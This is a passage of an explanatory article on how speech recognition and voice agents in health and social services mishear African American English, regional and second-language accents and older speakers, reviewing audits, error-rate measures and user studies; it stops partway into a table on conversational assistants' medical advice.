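# Speech recognition errors in health and social services and the harm to minoritised speakers

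## How voice services turn speech into action, and how they mishear

Automatic speech recognition, or speech recognition for short, is software that turns recorded or live speech into text. Doctors use it to write up consultations, and surgeries and benefit agencies use it to answer the telephone. A voice agent is a system that answers an organisation's telephone and handles or routes the caller's spoken request. A voice assistant is a consumer product, such as a smart speaker, that answers spoken questions.

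Speech recognition makes more mistakes with some groups of people, including speakers of African American English (a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak), people with strong regional or second-language accents, and people whose speech is affected by an illness. These are all minoritised speakers, meaning people whose way of speaking is treated as non-standard by institutions and technology because of their dialect, accent, language background or speech disability. The term attributes the problem to this treatment rather than to their speech. Markl and Lai point out in *Context-sensitive evaluation of automatic speech recognition* (2021) that no variety of a language is inherently more difficult than another. Developers have less of some varieties in the data they use to build and test their systems.

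### One call, step by step

Suppose a patient with diabetes rings a surgery and tells the voice agent that answers, "I ain't took my insulin since Monday." In the common design, a recogniser turns the audio into text, and a second program, now usually a large language model, uses the text to work out what the caller wants. The system then gives a spoken reply, makes a database entry or writes a note for the staff.

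Errors can start before the recogniser processes any speech. A traditional telephone line samples sound 8,000 times a second, which removes everything above 4 kHz, including much of what separates an "s" from an "f". Telephone compression also degrades women's speech more than men's, according to *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of some 400 studies. The software then relies largely on silence to decide when the caller has finished. People with dementia often need to pause mid-sentence to plan the rest, and people who stammer pause too, so the software cuts them off. Other voices in the room can also disrupt a call. In the simulated calls of *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), voice agents completed 39% of tasks in clean audio but 9% with a television on, and the logs show agents answering the broadcast. Callers notice such interruptions at once, but staff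 who read the request later see only that it is short or muddled.

The recogniser then produces the text. If it drops one word and writes "I took my insulin since Monday," the patient cannot see the error, and the rest of the system has no other version to compare it with. Very short answers are just as vulnerable to error. In *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of 32 studies of clinical note-taking, Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan (2026) report that Google's and Amazon's recognisers got "mm-hm" and "uh-uh" wrong in over 90% of cases, mostly by deleting or distorting them. A patient asked about chest pain may answer with only that sound. A recogniser can also hallucinate, adding text to the transcript that corresponds to nothing in the audio.

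In intent recognition, the service uses the recognised words to decide what the caller wants. Without "ain't", the insulin sentence looks like a report that all is well, when the caller urgently needs to speak to a nurse. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) gives a household example in which "Heat down" became "Feet down" and the system chose the wrong object and the wrong action. Most failures are less conspicuous. In *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, Wang, Su and Xiong (2026) deliberately altered transcripts and sorted the 216 cases in which the change made a correct action wrong. In 48% of them the system chose the right kind of action with a wrong detail, and in 19% it chose the wrong kind. A caller given an appointment on the wrong day will catch the mistake only if the agent reads the booking back.

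The reply is therefore the caller's best chance to find a mistake, but it can also go wrong. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, counts misreading a confirmation code aloud and going ahead without a required confirmation as failures. Callers who ask a question may not notice a wrong answer, because they don't already know the right one. In *VākQA* (2026), a set of spoken factual questions in Telugu, a recogniser replaced the word for ringworm with a similar-sounding one, and the language model answered "heat" instead of "fungus". Services that search documents for answers add a further risk. *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness* (2026) traced recognition errors in accented speech through multi-step searches and found that the searches amplified errors in names.

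In the last step, a person reads the written record or takes over the call from the voice agent (a hand-off). Alabbad and Alhoshan (2026), in *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*, warn that a language model can amplify the recogniser's mistakes before a clinician sees them. An attentive nurse might stop at "I took my insulin since Monday" because the English is slightly odd, but a summary that says "taking insulin since Monday" removes that clue. Atiku and colleagues list errors in radiology reports that leave no clue, such as "left" for "right" and "one" for "none". To find those, someone has to play the recording or ask the patient again. Checking is unreliable even when the speaker and the reader are the same person. In one emergency department covered by Atiku and colleagues' review, 71% of the notes doctors made with speech recognition contained an error.

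Some newer systems feed the audio straight into a language model without transcribing it first. The audio model in the household test often recovered the meaning where the transcript was badly wrong, and *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) found that such a model beat a comparable two-stage system in noise. But in one case in the household test, the audio model failed and the two-stage system succeeded because its transcript was correct. A surgery that wants a written record still needs a transcript.

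### Why recognisers do worse with some speech

A recogniser weighs two things: how well a string of words fits the sound, and how probable that string is as language. Older systems keep the two apart. Given the audio A, they choose the word sequence W with the highest value of

P(A | W) × P(W)

where the first term comes from an acoustic model, trained on recordings, and the second from a language model, trained on text. Each can work against a minoritised speaker.

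A recogniser's language model, which rates how probable a sequence of words is, can outweigh a better match to the sound. African American English has a "habitual be", which marks something that happens regularly, so "I be in my office by 7:30" means "I am usually there by 7:30". Martin and Tang (2020), in *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition*, explain how a recogniser could turn this into "I'll be in my office by 7:30", a statement about the future. To use invented numbers, if the sound fits "I be" three times as well as "I'll be", but the language model rates "I'll be" thirty times as probable, the wrong version comes out ten times as probable overall. In their tests, Google's recogniser got 72% of ordinary uses of "be" right but only 33% of habitual ones. It also made more errors on the words nearby. Martin and Tang call this a domino effect, in which a recogniser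 that has mistaken "melting" for "cooking" will then rate "rice" as more probable than "ice".

Unlike those 2020 systems, many current recognisers do both jobs in a single network, but they still rely on probable wording. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, cite an experiment by Magaro and colleagues in which three modern recognisers did better than human listeners on coherent sentences, but only about as well when the experimenters scrambled the surrounding words.

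Recognisers learn which words are probable from their training data, which contains little material from some groups of speakers. Mojarad and Tang report estimates that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in open text collections, and that common quality filters remove it more often than mainstream American English. *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024) lists "ain't" among the regular features of the variety ("He ain't been eating"), but the word is rare in several of the speech collections that developers use to train or test recognisers. The insulin sentence is therefore at risk both because it contains a rare word and because dropping that word leaves an ordinary phrase, "I took my insulin". Recordings of stammering, or of speech altered by Parkinson's disease, are also scarce.

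Mojarad and Tang also measured how two features of speech affect recognition errors, running five recognisers on 10,036 stretches of interview speech from 223 African American speakers. One feature was a pronunciation, the shortening of a final consonant cluster, as in "tes'" for "test", and the other was grammatical, the omission of "is" or "are", as in "She happy". Shortening a cluster made recognisers more likely to get that word wrong but hardly affected the words around it, adding at most about 3 errors per hundred words. When speakers left out "is" or "are", the five systems made 9.7 to 13.6 more errors per hundred words. Because the study compared naturally occurring sentences, other features that tend to accompany a missing "is" or "are" may account for part of the gap.

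In this study, the larger or better-trained version of a recogniser made fewer errors overall, but the extra errors associated with these two features did not reliably decrease. All five systems are modest by current standards, but Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, found that the accent gap did not reliably narrow across 16 prominent systems released between 2021 and 2025.

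### Word error rate

The usual measure of a recogniser is its word error rate (WER). The evaluator sets the machine's text beside a correct transcript, finds the smallest number of changes that would turn one into the other, and divides by the number of words actually spoken:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the recogniser substituted, D the number it deleted, I the number it inserted, and N the number of words the speaker said. Because insertions count as errors, the rate can exceed 100%.

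Suppose a patient says "I ain't took my insulin since Monday", which is seven words. If the recogniser deletes "ain't", the word error rate (WER) is 1/7, or 14%, and the patient now appears to have taken the medicine. If it instead writes "I ain't taken the insulin since Monday", the two substitutions double the WER to 2/7, or 29%, even though this transcript would mislead nobody.

Wang and colleagues measured this effect with matched pairs. They changed a single word or phrase in the transcript of each of 210 spoken requests to software assistants, varying only the part it played in the request. Changing a function word such as "the" reduced the share of correct actions by 2.9 percentage points, while changing a number reduced it by 21.9 points and changing a negation by 25.7. The speech was synthetic and the requests were not medical, but clinical evidence is consistent with the results.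 In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) had two clinicians compare 298 faulty transcripts of patients' remarks with what the patients had said. Some of the remarks came from live calls in which an automated agent checked on people after cataract surgery. The clinicians judged whether each error would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition, and WER tracked their ratings poorly. Measures that compare meaning did somewhat better but were still unreliable. The ratings themselves are somewhat uncertain, since the two clinicians at first agreed on only 79% of the remarks.

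WER also depends on who writes the correct transcript. If a speaker says "tes" and the transcript has "test", a recogniser that writes "tes" is marked wrong even though it rendered the sound accurately. An average over all speakers can also hide a group for whom the system barely works. An audit addresses this by running the same recogniser on speech from different groups and comparing the errors.

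### How small gaps grow over a call

A telephone request usually depends on the agent getting several details right. Suppose a call needs six items: name, date of birth, postcode, medicine, reason for calling and preferred time. If the agent gets each item right 95% of the time, and errors are independent, it completes 74% of calls (0.95⁶). At 85% per item, it completes 38% (0.85⁶), so a ten-point difference in accuracy per item produces a 36-point difference in completed calls. These figures are illustrative.

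Real errors cluster in particular calls, because the voice and the line stay the same throughout, so more calls are entirely free of error than a calculation that assumes independent errors would give. Repetition also helps. If the agent detected every failure and had one more try at each item, with the same odds, the completion rates would rise to 98.5% and 87%. But callers in the worse-served group would have to repeat themselves three times as often, and a recogniser that has missed a surname once is quite likely to miss it again.

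In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that mishears a caller's name, so the identity check fails. The caller spells the name out, and the agent may then get the letters wrong or fail to put them together. They tested three commercial voice agents on 278 simulated customer-service tasks. The agents completed 31–51% of tasks with clear American voices, and 26–38% once the testers added varied accents, noise and interruptions. A leading model working in text completed 85%. Of the added difficulties, accents reduced performance the most overall, but they cut the performance of xAI's agent by more than a third and had almost no effect on Google's. The effect of a caller's accent therefore depends a good deal on which product the organisation has bought.

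### Three kinds of harm

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) reviews 172 works on the harm that automated systems cause. Three of its categories of harm closely fit speech recognition.

A quality-of-service harm occurs when a service works worse for one group, so that its members lose time, have to make more effort or can't use the service. A claimant who must say a reference number four times to a benefits line has suffered one, even if they get through in the end. Choi and Choi (2025), in *Fairness of Automatic Speech Recognition*, call the lost time "temporal taxation". They estimate that it could add two or three minutes to a five-minute call for a speaker of African American English, assuming each error takes 10 to 15 seconds to repair.

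An allocative harm is the loss of a good or an opportunity, such as when a benefits line never matches a claimant's name to a record and a payment stops because a deadline has passed. The boundary is not fixed, since Lin and colleagues count markedly worse service as an allocative harm in itself. Separating worse service from outright loss distinguishes a caller who was delayed from one who went without.

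A system causes representational harm when it demeans a group or treats its way of speaking as wrong. A surgery's voice agent does this if it responds to a patient's ordinary dialect by asking them to "speak properly", even if it then books the appointment. Choi and Choi argue that persistent misrecognition is a form of disrespect whatever the machine's wording, because it signals that some voices are less worth the effort to understand.

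## Which speakers are misheard, and how often

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested commercial speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with Black and white Americans. On average, the five systems had a word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Later audits of speech recognition routinely cite this study.

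### Five commercial systems in 2020

Linguists had recorded the interviews to study how people talk. The Black speakers came from Princeville, a rural community in North Carolina, from Washington, DC, and from Rochester, New York, and used African American English to varying degrees. The white speakers came from Sacramento and rural Humboldt County in California. The researchers cut the interviews into snippets of 5 to 50 seconds in which only the interviewee spoke, and matched the two sets on speaker age, gender and snippet length. Age and gender also affect error rates, so without matching, differences in them could have looked like a racial gap. The matched set held 2,141 snippets from each group, or 19.8 hours of speech from 73 Black and 42 white speakers.

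All five systems made many more errors with Black speakers than with white speakers. Microsoft's, the most accurate, had error rates of 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers, while Apple's, the least accurate, had rates of 45% and 23%. The average error rate was highest for Black men, at 41%, compared with 30% for Black women, 21% for white men and 17% for white women. Transcripts with an error rate above 50% are close to useless, and they made up 23% of those for Black speakers' snippets, compared with 1.6% for white speakers' snippets.

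### Sound and grammar

Koenecke and colleagues then looked for the cause of the gap. Vocabulary did not explain it, since 98–99% of the words each group used were words the systems could produce. They had no access to the companies' language models, so they used three public ones, including GPT-2, to measure perplexity, which is higher when text is harder for a model to predict. GPT-2's perplexity was 45 for the Black speakers' words and 55 for the white speakers', partly because the Black speakers used fewer different words. By this measure, the Black speakers' speech should have been slightly easier to transcribe. Some individual constructions in it were harder to predict, however: "he a pastor" had a perplexity of 305, compared with 67 for "he's a pastor".

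The researchers next compared 206 phrases of five to eight words, such as "and my mother was a", that had each been said by both a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and about the same age. Because the words were the same, the language models should not have caused a difference in errors. Yet the systems made about twice as many errors when the speaker was Black, roughly 19 per hundred words against 10. The researchers concluded that the gap came mainly from the acoustic models, and that the likely cause was too little training audio from Black speakers. They inferred that shortage from the results, not from the companies' training data.

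The phrase test shows that pronunciation and rhythm are enough to produce a gap, but it doesn't rule out an effect of grammar, because phrases that both groups happen to say contain little of the grammar distinctive to African American English. Such grammar was also uncommon in the interviews. A linguist who coded 150 of the Black speakers' snippets found an average of 3.5 features of pronunciation in each but only 0.5 features of grammar. Mojarad and Tang later found that leaving out "is" or "are" goes with many more errors than shortening a consonant cluster. The two findings are compatible, because a feature that causes many errors where it occurs can still have little effect on an average if it is rare.

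The study could not fully separate race from region, because all the Black speakers lived in the eastern United States and all the white speakers in California. The coded snippets give some reason to think that dialect mattered more than region, because error rates rose with the number of African American English features per word. Speakers in Rochester used the fewest of these features, and their median error rate was 20%, close to Sacramento's 18%. Speakers in Princeville used the most, and their median was 38%, although those interviews were also older and recorded on cassette tape. The speakers were talking to an interviewer rather than asking a machine for something, so the study measured transcription errors and not their consequences.

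### Black speakers and current recognisers

Many newer recognisers use a large language model to write the transcript. These models learn mostly from standard written English, so they might widen the gap. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine freely downloadable recognisers, five of them built around a language model. The test used Fair-Speech, Meta's collection of about 26,470 recordings of Americans reading from the same set of sentences. Of the seven ethnic groups in the collection, Black speakers had the highest error rate with all nine recognisers.

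The table gives error rates for six of the nine recognisers. Wav2Vec2 has no language model, OpenAI's Whisper learned one from its training transcripts, and the last three contain a separate large language model.

| Recogniser | White speakers | Black speakers | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large | 26.3% | 41.6% | 15.3 | 1.6 |
| Whisper-small | 10.5% | 18.6% | 8.1 | 1.8 |
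| Whisper-large-v3 | 9.4% | 10.2% | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 7.6% | 12.1% | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 4.9% | 11.7% | 6.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 2.8% | 8.5% | 5.7 | 3.0 |

Qwen3-ASR-1.7B has the lowest error rate for Black speakers, but also the highest ratio of Black to white error rates in the table, because its error rate for white speakers is even lower. In a request of 50 words, it would make about four errors for a Black speaker and one or two for a white speaker. Whisper-large-v3 has close error rates for the two groups, with overlapping margins of error. The gap is small partly because its error rate for white speakers is high compared with its 3.3% rate for Asian speakers.

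Whether newer models have "closed the gap" therefore depends on the measure. The systems of 2020 had a difference of 16 points between the error rates for Black and white speakers, and a ratio of 1.8. Most of the recognisers in the table have a smaller difference, but only Whisper-large-v3 has a clearly smaller ratio. The fall in absolute error is a real gain, because a caller's chance of getting through depends on how many errors the system makes on their own speech. The ratio shows which group still has most of the remaining errors. Ginjala and colleagues recommend reporting both. Their headline measure divides the worst-served group's error rate by the best-served group's. For Whisper-large-v3 it is 3.1, but this compares Black speakers with Asian speakers, not with white speakers.

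### Reading aloud and conversation

The figures from Fair-Speech and the 2020 study do not form a trend, because the people in Fair-Speech were reading aloud while those in the 2020 study were talking. Readers say complete sentences that someone else wrote, usually in standard grammar. People in conversation restart, trail off, run words together and use their own dialect.

*Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects* (Torgbi, Clayman and colleagues, 2025) tested Whisper-large-v3 on real calls to two Scottish organisations, whose callers ask about matters such as debt, welfare benefits and housing. The error rate was 33.6% on calls to an advice charity in the north-east and 22.2% on calls to a housing association in the south-east, compared with 3.6% on studio recordings of people from across the British Isles reading aloud.

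Accent is only one possible reason for this difference. The calls also had poorer sound, specialist vocabulary and two people in conversation. Some of the "errors" were only differences of style between the human and machine transcripts, such as British and American spellings. The studio recordings are publicly available, so Whisper may have been trained on them. The figures cover the organisations' advisers as well as the callers, and do not compare Scottish callers with English callers on the same line. They are therefore weak evidence of how much a Scottish accent contributes, though they are good evidence of how a widely used recogniser performs on calls to such services. Extra training on similar calls reduced both error rates.

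There is less evidence on how current systems handle African American English in conversation than there was for the systems of 2020. Mojarad and Tang used interviews from the same collection as Koenecke and colleagues but included no white speakers, so their results show which features are associated with errors but don't measure the racial gap. They cite two evaluations from 2024, with Whisper among the models tested, in which performance for speakers of African American English remained uneven. Researchers have also compared Black and white patients in recordings of home nursing visits. When Black speakers read aloud, current recognisers make far fewer errors than the 2020 systems made with white speakers in interviews, but the ratio of errors between the groups has mostly not fallen. No comparable measurement supports the claim that the gap has closed in ordinary conversation.

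### Regional British accents

The bank NatWest tested how well a spoken financial assistant would handle British accents. For *Mind the Accent Gap*, Haq, Rudovic and colleagues (2026) asked 90 people to record scripted questions about their spending and kept 2,919 recordings. They grouped the speakers as Scottish, Southern English, Other British (including Welsh, Northern Irish, Yorkshire, Manchester and Midlands accents) and Non-British. They ran 11 set-ups of current speech recognisers on the clean recordings and on copies with added noise, echo, competing voices or telephone-line effects.

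In most set-ups, error rates for the accent groups were within about three percentage points of each other, and Southern English speakers did not always do better. Whisper Turbo, for example, had an error rate of 18.2% for Southern English speakers and 16.1% for Scottish speakers. The exception was Qwen3-ASR-1.7B when it processed the audio in one-second pieces, which gave error rates of 22.2% for Scottish speakers and 12.9% for Southern English speakers. When it processed each recording whole, the rates were 11.4% and 11.8% respectively.

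A live voice agent has to start transcribing before the caller has finished, so it probably processes the audio in pieces. An organisation could choose a recogniser because it did well in an audit of complete recordings, then introduce a gap in accuracy between accents through the way it installs the system.

The Other British group had the highest error rate in 8 of the 11 set-ups. With every recogniser, the assistant also took wrong actions most often for this group under most sound conditions. The group had only about 20 speakers, with at least five regional accents among them, so the test cannot show which accents caused the problems. Sound quality made a bigger difference than accent in nearly every case. The average error rate was 6.0% on clean recordings, 12.9% on a simulated telephone line and 28.6% when several kinds of interference occurred together.

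In Metzger and colleagues' comparison of systems released between 2021 and 2025, the error rate on scripted sentences averaged about 9 percentage points higher for Irish English than for standard southern British speech. The gap shrank over the period as a whole but grew with each of the most recent releases, returning to that average with the newest system, Meta's Omnilingual.

### Second-language speakers

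Metzger and colleagues compared mainstream American English with the second-language accent that systems recognised worst in each set of recordings. The average difference reached 26 points for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*. These figures therefore describe the people at greatest risk, not the typical second-language speaker. Differences were also larger in unscripted speech, and some of the latest systems still had a gap of 10 points on scripted sentences and 20 on unscripted ones.

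The gap narrowed by a statistically reliable amount in only two of the eight sets of recordings, one of them the set with Irish English. Error rates for some accents rose sharply from one system to the next. On one list of short sentences, the error rate for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, was 65 percentage points higher with Meta's MMS, released in 2023, than with an earlier version of Whisper. The error rate for mainstream American English never rose by that much. The researchers attribute this pattern to what developers check before release. The technical reports for the 16 systems describe 61 evaluations on English speech, of which only 12 considered accent at all. The systems come from different companies, so the jumps do not represent upgrades of one product, but an organisation that changes supplier could expose its callers to a similar one.

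A larger model can also make more errors than a smaller one from the same company. Ginjala and colleagues tested 511 recordings of Indian-accented English from Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers reading sentences aloud. The error rate fell from 17.6% with Whisper-small to 13.2% with Whisper-medium, then rose to 19.0% with Whisper-large-v3, the largest version. Half of the largest version's errors were words it had added. It transcribed "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" as the fluent but wrong "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had an error rate of 7.8% on the Indian-accented recordings, compared with 5.8% for American accents. Whisper also invents text when transcribing people with aphasia, a language impairment.

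That gap was narrow only when the sound was clean. With moderate background noise, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's error rate rose to 11.3% for Indian accents but fell slightly for Canadian ones, from 4.6% to 3.9%. Silence affected Whisper-small even more unevenly. When the researchers inserted a pause a quarter as long as the recording, its error rate roughly quadrupled for African accents but barely changed for Canadian ones. Many callers pause while they look for a letter or a reference number.

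*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) provides some evidence that current models can handle accents evenly. Two language models that accept speech directly, OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni, transcribed six synthetic accents with error rates between 5.8% and 9.1%, and the study found no accent that they systematically got wrong. But a speech synthesiser reads a fixed text fluently, and its accents may be milder or more regular than a real speaker's.

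Recognition errors can also harm the person listening. Caption phones display the other party's words as text for people who are deaf or hard of hearing, so a patient using one may misunderstand a doctor's instructions because of the doctor's accent. Omnicuris, a medical education site, describes a benchmarking study of recognisers from Microsoft, IBM and Google, the kind of software that such phones rely on. All of them made more errors with a range of global accents than with a Midwestern American broadcasting accent, and their captions preserved less of the meaning. Omnicuris doesn't name the study's authors or give figures, so its summary adds little to the estimates above.

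### Older speakers

Results for older people vary more between recognisers. In the Fair-Speech recordings, Whisper-large-v3 had an error rate of 11.4% for people aged 46 to 65 and 5.0% for those aged 18 to 22. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had its lowest error rate, 2.8%, for the older group. The age bands stop at 65, so these figures leave out many of the people who use health services most.

Studies of older people suggest that health, as well as age, affects error rates. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) cites a test in which older people read commands to a voice assistant. The error rate was 22% for those without cognitive impairment and 27% for those with mild cognitive impairment. In another study it cites, which included spontaneous speech, rates ranged from 15% to 34% for the healthy group and from 23% to 34% for people with memory complaints,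 mild impairment or dementia. The ranges overlap, so the speaker's task can matter as much as the diagnosis.

van Dijk, Kuiper and colleagues (2025), in *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?*, worked with something closer to a real service, recordings of older Dutch adults talking to a health chatbot. General multilingual recognisers did better than ones with extra training on older people's Dutch, although some of what people said still produced high error rates. This is encouraging for services that cannot afford a specialised system. It does not measure an age gap, which would require younger people talking to the same chatbot.

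The effect of age is also hard to isolate, because older people in many places use more of the local dialect. *Back to Basics* (2026), an evaluation of seven recognisers, dealt with this by hand-picking recordings in which the main difficulty was the effects of ageing on the voice, such as breathiness, tremor and slower articulation. This measures the effect of age more cleanly, but it leaves out older people with strong dialects, who may be misheard for both reasons.

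### Race, dialect and accent

Audits often treat race, dialect and accent as interchangeable. An accent is a way of pronouncing a language. A dialect also includes grammar and vocabulary, such as the "ain't" in the insulin example. Race is a social category that does not determine how anyone speaks. Many Black Americans use little African American English, as the Rochester interviews show. Other groups also share some of its features. Mojarad and Tang note, for example, that white working-class speakers in the American South shorten consonant clusters too.

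How an audit groups speakers affects what it can find. Fair-Speech records ethnicity and gives everyone the same sentences, so it can detect differences in pronunciation but not the effect of dialect grammar. It also groups Black speakers who use African American English with those who do not, so the average probably understates the error rate for those who do. Common Voice groups speakers by accent. Its "US" group would include any contributors who speak African American English, and the group's average could hide a high error rate for them.

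Grouping speakers only by first language can even make native English speakers appear to be at a disadvantage. In the Fair-Speech collection, Whisper-large-v3 had an error rate of 8.2% for people whose first language was English and 3.8% for people whose first language was Mandarin. Ginjala and colleagues explain that the native English speakers were disproportionately Black or Native American, so the comparison by first language was partly a comparison by ethnicity.

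Accents are hard to group when people describe their own. The 90 people in the NatWest test described their accents in 76 different ways, which the researchers had to fit into four groups. For a public service, the most useful audit would record ethnicity, accent and use of dialect separately. Data on ethnicity would show whether a racial group gets worse service, and data on accent and dialect would show developers what they need to fix.

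### Why audits rarely use real calls

Almost all of these figures come from interviews, volunteers or paid recordings. The Scottish calls are the exception, and the precautions around them help to explain why researchers rarely use real calls. Callers to an advice charity talk about debts, relationships and immigration status. Torgbi and colleagues worked with a licensed transcription company that already served the two organisations, and they withheld the organisations' names. Only people bound by confidentiality agreements could handle the calls, and the researchers took most of their published examples of errors from the studio recordings instead. They also had to destroy the data within three months, so nobody can now test a newer recogniser on the same calls.

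An audit also needs people to transcribe every word by hand and decide which group each caller belongs to. The Scottish team labelled accents by hand. Ethnicity is harder to label because nobody can reliably hear it, and linking recordings to callers' personal files would raise further privacy questions.

Researchers therefore keep reusing the same public collections, even as the recordings become dated. More than a third of the speech segments that Mojarad and Tang analysed came from interviews recorded in Detroit and Washington between 1966 and 1969. Public recordings can also end up in the training data of the systems they are used to test, which makes a system appear more accurate than it would be with new speakers. Metzger and colleagues reduced a related problem by choosing recordings that none of the 16 systems' developers had used in their published evaluations.

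Recordings of real calls would also be incomplete, because they include only people who rang and stayed on the line. An error rate based on these recordings would leave out anyone who has given up on the automated system or who asks a daughter to ring instead.

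## Black older adults asking a smart speaker about their health

In *It's Kind of Like Code-Switching*, Harrington, Garg and colleagues (2022) had 30 Black older adults ask health questions to a Google Home, a smart speaker without a screen. They studied how participants reworded a question after a failure and when they dropped it. This let them observe people who gave up on the machine, whom recordings of calls leave out.

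The researchers recruited 34 people from low-income neighbourhoods in Chicago and Detroit, but four dropped out because of ill health or internet trouble. The remaining 30 participants were 25 women and 5 men between 60 and 84 years old. Seventeen had a university degree, and the researchers acknowledge that the group was unusually well educated. Seventeen had never used a smart speaker, and three of those did not know what one was.

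The study ran from March 2020 to January 2021 and had three stages. For five days, participants kept a paper diary of health questions they might ask a search engine, a health website or a voice assistant. Researchers then interviewed them about the diaries. Finally, after some instruction and practice, each participant used the Google Home in a one-to-one session. The researcher asked them to find out about a new medicine, the symptoms of high blood pressure, a diet for diabetes and a health topic of their own choice.

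Participants asked 200 health questions during the sessions. Of these, 39 were about managing a condition they already had, 39 about the doses, interactions or side effects of medicines, 35 about recognising or understanding an illness, 30 about diet, and 19 about safe ranges for measurements such as blood pressure. These counts partly reflect the set tasks. A wrong answer to some questions, such as whether it is safe to drink eucalyptus oil, could do harm. Some participants asked for health figures specific to Black people, and the device often replied that it did not understand.

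### Where the exchanges failed

The most common problem was with the wake phrase, which comes before the device transcribes a request. A Google Home responds only after someone says "Hey Google" or "Okay Google", and all but two participants had trouble with this. One began 13 of 14 requests with "Google" alone, and others said "Hi Google", as they might to a person. They repeated themselves, spoke louder or pronounced the phrase very carefully, none of which helps if the phrase is wrong. Earlier studies of older people had found the same difficulty, so it is weak evidence about the effect of dialect.

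The device also cut people off. One woman said she was a borderline diabetic and asked for "any information on preventions for diabetes". Google's log of the request ended at "any information", leaving out what she wanted information about, and she got a general answer about glucose intolerance. The device had dropped 4 of her 12 words, a word error rate of 33%.

In other cases the device said that it could not help or had no information. Some requests were outside its abilities, such as reciting the Lord's Prayer. Others failed because of their wording. When a woman asked "how do I find if I'm diabetic", the device could not answer, but "what do I do if I'm diabetic" brought up the early signs of diabetes, which she had wanted to know.

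People asking a smart speaker a question may not be able to tell whether it misrecognised their words or failed to find a relevant answer, but the two problems need different remedies. Training a recogniser on more African American English would help with misrecognised words, but not when the search software cannot match a correctly transcribed question to an answer. Harrington and colleagues compared their recordings with Google's logs, but they did not calculate an error rate, and none of the exchanges they reproduce contains a misrecognised word. Their study is therefore better evidence of how a voice assistant fails people than of how often it misrecognises their words.

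### Code-switching for a machine

Linguists use "code-switching" to mean moving between languages, or between varieties of one language. The participants used it to mean shifting towards standard English depending on who was listening, which they had done with other people for decades. "We do it all the time", one woman said. With the Google Home, participants said they avoided "gonna", "wanna" and "fixin'", chose different words and let their voices rise and fall less. Before they first spoke to it, some had already assumed they would need to do this.

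Working out how to phrase questions for the speaker took effort. One woman said she would have to write her questions down first, and another said that working out how to ask was "defeating my purpose", because she wanted the answer at once. Some participants abandoned a question and asked about something else. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025) describes such adaptation as "invisible labor". This effort is a quality-of-service harm. Many participants also blamed themselves for the failures.

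Other studies confirm that people make these adjustments. In *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, 28 of 30 African American users said they changed how they spoke to voice technology. Cohn and Mengesha (2024), in *African American English speakers' pitch variation and rate adjustments*, recorded 19 Black adults asking the same questions as if to a voice assistant, to a friend or relative, and to a stranger. The speakers talked more slowly and with less variation in pitch to the imagined assistant.

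The size of these adjustments did not depend on how often a speaker reported recognition errors. That might mean people have a general way of talking to machines, whatever their own experience. But all 19 speakers had experienced problems with voice technology, according to the journal's publisher, AIP Publishing, so there may have been too little variation among them to reveal a link. The study also had no speakers from other groups, so it cannot show whether Black speakers adjust more than other people do.

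These studies also did not test whether code-switching works. Using standard grammar probably helps, but it is unlikely to remove the disadvantage, because Koenecke and colleagues found a gap even when Black and white speakers said the same words. Harrington's participants also said that planning each phrase made them pause, which makes the device more likely to cut them off.

### What the interviews can establish

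Harrington and colleagues argue that cultural background explains many of the breakdowns better than age or inexperience does. Their participants had a lifetime's practice in noticing when a listener expected standard English, and they recognised that they needed it with the device too. This is good evidence that they felt pressure to change how they spoke, which an error rate could not have shown. The lead researchers on data collection were also Black, and the team believes participants spoke more openly about code-switching as a result.

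The interviews cannot show how much dialect contributed to participants' difficulties. More than half the participants were new to smart speakers, and no white adults of similar age, education and experience did the same tasks. The paper usually reports that "many" or "some" participants described code-switching, without giving a percentage to compare with other groups. People who volunteer through community centres may also differ from their neighbours. To isolate the effect of dialect, researchers would need to have the same people ask the same questions with and without code-switching, and check each transcript against the recording.

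A small study can show that a problem exists and how it unfolds. One question cut off partway is enough to show that a device can answer half a request as if it were the whole. But a health service cannot use a small study to estimate how many of its patients will have this experience, or to predict whether they will stop asking.

### Acting on the answer

Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues (2018), in *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information*, studied what people would do with the assistants' answers. They tested Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant in a university laboratory in Boston in the winter of 2017–18, so their figures describe products that have since changed a great deal.

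Each of the 54 participants used each assistant for two medicine problems and one emergency. In one problem, the participant was to imagine having a headache, a nut allergy and asthma while taking a blood thinner. Participants read each problem, gave it back, and had up to five minutes to question the assistant in their own words before saying what they would do. A doctor and a pharmacist rated the worst harm that could result from those actions.

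Participants settled on an action in 168 of the 394 tasks with complete data. The two judges rated 49 of these actions as potentially harmful, including 27 that could have been fatal.

| Assistant | Tasks | Participant chose an action | Potentially harmful | Potentially fatal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
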